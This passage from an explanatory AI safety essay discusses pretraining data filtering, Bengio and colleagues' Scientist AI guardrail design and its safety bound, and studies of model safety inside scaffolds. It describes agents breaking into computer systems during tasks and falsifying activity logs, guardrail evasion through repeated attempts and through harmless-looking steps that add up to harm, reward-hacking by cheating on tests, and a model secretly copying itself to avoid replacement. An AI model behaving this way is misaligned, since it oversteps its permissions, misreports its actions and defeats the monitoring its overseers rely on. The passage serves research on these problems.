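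A filtered model may also understand misconduct less well. A model that has never read about programs cheating on tests may be less likely to try cheating during reinforcement learning. But if it happens to find a way to cheat and is rewarded for it, it will have less reason to recognise that its developers would object. It might also be worse at noticing when another AI cheats, or at helping researchers study the problem. Nobody has shown that filtering weakens a model's understanding in this way, but it is plausible, because Tice and colleagues found that extra stories of badly behaved AIs left a model less misaligned after post-training.

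The most serious drawback of filtering could be false assurance. A developer might test a filtered model in a simple loop, see it fail and announce that it can't become an agent, when the test shows only that the model imitates agents badly. The developer might then release the weights or drop other safeguards because the model seemed harmless, and someone else could still turn it into an agent by connecting it to a planner or fine-tuning it on public records.

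### Measuring the cost of restoring agency

The most useful measurement would be the total cost, including computing, data and any human labour, of turning a filtered model into an agent as good as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi's method is a good starting point because it lets the attacker use whichever fine-tuning settings work fastest. For agency, researchers would also have to try reinforcement learning, demonstrations in the prompt and planners, and report the cheapest method that worked.

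Measurements of how much training it takes to add agency after filtering should count tokens until the model succeeds at long tasks. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a filtered model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. But their model with filtering and extra steps was still worse at medical questions than the one with filtering alone, even after much more fine-tuning. A model could likewise learn to predict an agent's log before it could do the agent's job.

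Researchers would need to repeat the measurement at several model sizes, because results from a small model may not hold for a large one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and that this took more computation in larger models. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models grew.

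Researchers could also test filtering as a defence against unintended goals. They could measure whether a filtered model still behaves better than its unfiltered twin once both are equally capable agents, and how well each model spots misconduct in other agents' logs. If restoring agency took only a few hundred public records but the filtered model still behaved better, filtering would be worth doing to improve the model's tendencies, and developers would need other safeguards against people who want to build agents. If the better behaviour also disappeared, there would be little reason to accept the loss of capability.

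## Is an agent safer when its goals sit in outside code?

Filtering alone is unlikely to stop people from building agents, so it matters what kind they build. Reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations put goals and habits into a model's weights. A planner instead keeps the goal and the choice of action in ordinary code outside the predictor. The planner may be safer because people can read its goal and change it.

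### The case for readable goals

The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC uses a photograph as its goal, and anyone can look at the photograph or replace it. A trained policy's goal is in its weights, which are much harder to read, and it may differ from the goal the developer meant to teach. For example, a robot rewarded for fetching a cup that always stands by the sink might learn to go to the sink instead, and the developer would find out only when somebody moved the cup.

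An agent that runs in a loop like ReAct's falls in between. Anyone can read the goal in its prompt, but habits from the model's training can affect which actions it chooses in ways the prompt doesn't mention.

Bengio and colleagues argue for putting all the agency outside the model. In their design, code or people outside the predictor can search databases, run programs and carry out plans, and anyone can inspect the goals and actions. They offer this in response to the objection that a system that only predicts would lose out to agents. Their condition is that nobody may train the predictor on the results of its own actions, because it might then learn to steer events.

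### Three pillars of agency

Their design, Scientist AI, is the most developed form of this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that sets out the research plan, breaks agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can do almost nothing.
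- **Goal-directedness** means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one whose training gives one category double weight does.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

The paper claims that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways it describes, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to report probabilities.

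The paper acknowledges that a scaffold could restore both missing pillars. It proposes using a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous requests, along with security measures and laws.

### How agency might still emerge

Goals could also emerge without anyone adding them. A predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. Scientist AI therefore trains on a fixed dataset, where changing the world can't improve its score.

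Some forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A reassuring forecast might have saved the bank. Either forecast would be correct, so the choice between them gives the predictor influence. One remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Questions with contradictory premises also have more than one acceptable answer, and the system should reject them.

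The predictor starts afresh with every question so that it can't carry a long plan from one to the next. A goal could also be part of one of the theories that the predictor uses to explain its data. The paper considers this unlikely because the design favours short theories, and ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data is considered. But it calls for more research on this threat. The argument also applies only to instructions that don't help explain the data, and a theory of human history would need to include people with goals to explain what happened.

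### Relabelling text instead of removing it

Filtering would remove some of the text in which people pursue goals or deceive each other, whereas Bengio and colleagues would keep that text and change what a model learns from it.

Before training, a program would turn nearly every document into a record of who said what, and when. A page arguing that the Earth is flat would become "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that...", and even "Hello!" would become a record that a particular person said hello. The program would record only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts.

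The predictor then has to explain each record. Whenever someone claims X, training makes the predictor estimate separately whether X is true and use that estimate in its explanation. One fact can explain what many people wrote, so Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn about the world as well as about what people say.

If a story contains the line "I must not let them switch me off", an ordinary language model learns to write that line in similar circumstances, while Scientist AI is meant to learn that an author gave those words to a character, and to work out why. Relabelling would also leave the meringue recipe in the data, so it could keep information that a filter might remove about what actions do.

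Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling program must achieve, but they don't yet provide a finished algorithm, and they report no experiments. The full design also requires training a predictor from scratch, because a pretrained language model would already have learned to imitate people.

Relabelling would not remove the ability to imitate agents either. To show that the predictor would lose none of a language model's abilities, Bengio and colleagues explain how to recover next-word predictions from it, by asking how probable each possible next word is given the text so far. Someone could use the same method to predict an agent's next move and run the result in a loop. Like filtering, relabelling protects against unintended goals but does much less to stop a person who wants an agent.

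### Training that ignores consequences

The second part of the design is a rule that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. If two versions fit the data equally well but one gives forecasts that would increase the developer's sales, the developer must not choose it for that reason. The developer also must not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

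Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider swaps of future outcomes that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. The rule requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped version alike.

To illustrate what this symmetry can prevent, they use a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the forecast affects the direction. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 has to come with an equal pull towards −5. But it could steer towards zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on which outcomes the symmetries swap. It is also weaker in practice, because the design requires only the training process to be symmetric, and a half-trained predictor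 may not be symmetric.

### The harm threshold

The third part is the scaffold, which decides what to release. It uses the predictor as a guardrail, a check that can block an output or action. The designers first describe a harmful event $H$ in words. For each answer, the scaffold then compares the predicted risk of $H$ if it releases the answer with the risk if it withholds it:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid \text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid \text{withhold})$$

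Here $Q$ is the predictor's probability and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.7, and so does raising it from 0.01% to 0.02%. The check therefore responds to small risks that grow by a large factor.

The same check can apply to an agent's actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that proposes installing a patch for a software flaw. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares those estimates with limits that people have set.

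### The safety bound

A predictor could defeat this check by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place. They prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both factors are defined by grouping predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 20,000. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a million, the bound would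 be 1, which rules nothing out.

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small is that harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error has an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since real errors are not independent. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training receives no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

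The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, so the result is only as convincing as the argument that both factors are small. Nobody can calculate either factor. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it. They also couldn't measure $R_{\text{shell}}$ just by generating random networks, because almost none would predict as well as a trained one.

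The wider safety case also assumes that the data and the predictor's starting beliefs are not biased towards harmful outcomes, and that the guardrail is adequate even when the predictor is ideal. With enough computation, the predictor should approach that ideal, and it would then be safe under the second assumption, without any claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. This fallback doesn't cover a predictor whose training stops early.

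Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of any agentic scaffold built on the predictor. It concerns whether the predictor itself has dangerous tendencies, so it doesn't show that an agent with its goals in outside code is safe.

### A bad goal in plain sight

A planner with a bad goal is dangerous wherever the goal is stored. The goal of Tallinn's master program, to minimise atmospheric oxygen, would fit on one readable line, but reading it would help only someone who wanted to stop the program and could. A person who set that goal on purpose could also delete the guardrail.

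The best argument for keeping an agent's goals in readable outside code is that it helps people who are trying to be careful. A developer can review a goal before running the program, and an inspector can compare it with what the developer promised. Both checks are harder when the goal is hidden in a network's weights.

But harm can also come from the way an agent pursues a harmless goal. Lu and Bengio describe several incidents from 2026 in which agents did unauthorised things, such as breaking into real computer systems, while working on tasks people had given them. Reading the assigned goals would not have revealed the problem, so Lu and Bengio recommend checking actions as well, with limits on tools and permissions, independent verification, and monitoring that the agent can't detect or alter.

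A guardrail that checks actions has to withstand the planner's search, which tends to find errors in the predictor. Suppose the mental-health chatbot were trying to do harm and could rewrite each reply up to 1,000 times until the guardrail passed it. With the same independent 1% error rate, it would have about a 65% chance of getting a harmful reply past the guardrail on all 10,000 occasions. Because the search would pick out the predictor's errors, they would not need to be coordinated. Limiting the chatbot to ten attempts per reply would make the chance negligible again, but only if the errors were independent. In practice, wording that worked once would probably work again.

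### Predicting agents without becoming one

Because agents wrote the training text, critics of ordinary language models fear that a predictor that models agents well might adopt their goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can include a malicious agent in its account of the world without sharing the agent's goals, much as a detective can predict what a burglar will do without wanting to steal. If an honest predictor inferred that such an agent was at work, it should also forecast more harm, which would make the guardrail stricter.

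They acknowledge that a network might still contain goals or beliefs that it never expresses in words. Their design makes the predictor justify difficult answers with statements people can read, and training penalises justifications that don't fit together. They say this only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model has learned.

This reply relies on the special training, so it doesn't cover an agent that someone builds today by connecting an ordinary language model to a planner. The goal in the planner's code would be readable, but the forecasts would come from a model that had learned to imitate people and, in most cases, to please them.

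### Readable steps and long plans

A person could read every step of a plan and still not understand what the plan would do. For example, they could check a thousand lines of commands one at a time and miss what the commands do together.

The harm threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose the scaffold blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5 or more, and a plan has ten steps that each raise them by 0.4. Every step passes, but if the increases add up, a risk that starts at 1% ends at about 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable steps can combine into something harmful, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions. A developer could also use the predictor to estimate the risk of the whole plan, but long-range forecasts are less reliable.

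The records may not be accurate either. In one incident that Lu and Bengio describe, agents worked out how to make an activity log show a different command from the one they had run. Those agents chose their own actions, unlike a simple planner, whose code records what it does. This is an advantage of simple outside code, but a scaffold that lets a language model write and run programs loses that advantage.

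### Does a scaffold change how safely a model behaves?

Developers often test a model's safety by asking it questions directly, before anyone puts it in a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the results still hold inside one. Six models answered up to 2,617 questions each, both directly and in three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored answers. The questions tested for social bias, belief in common falsehoods, agreeing with a user's opinions (sycophancy) and refusing the wrong requests.

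One scaffold was a ReAct loop. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. The table shows the share of safe answers when the models answered directly, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
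|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference. Some models' scores changed by more than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

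Much of the average drop with map-reduce may come from the test format, since most questions were multiple choice but the copies that worked on the parts rarely saw the answer options. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without options. With options, 33.7% of answers were not sycophantic, compared with 53.3% without, although the two formats also used different scoring methods. Map-reduce had its largest effect on the questions about common falsehoods, where correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Splitting up a question can make a model answer it badly without making the model less inclined to behave safely.

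The small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about real agents. The models had only a calculator, a search of the prompt and a scratchpad, and no opportunity to harm anyone. They used a tool in about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had records. Gringras also cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for agents in physical or simulated surroundings, which found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

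All six models had been through post-training, and they still chose the answers in every scaffold. The experiment therefore doesn't compare goals in outside code with goals learned in training. That comparison would require giving a planner and a trained policy the same task and the same opportunities to cause harm.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) doubt that answers to questions can predict what agents do. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work might have to infer the replacement from an email about an upgrade, found among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It might have the tools to copy itself, though nobody would ask whether it would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open empirical question how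 well questionnaire answers predict behavior in such settings. Their doubt also applies to Tice and colleagues' filtering results.
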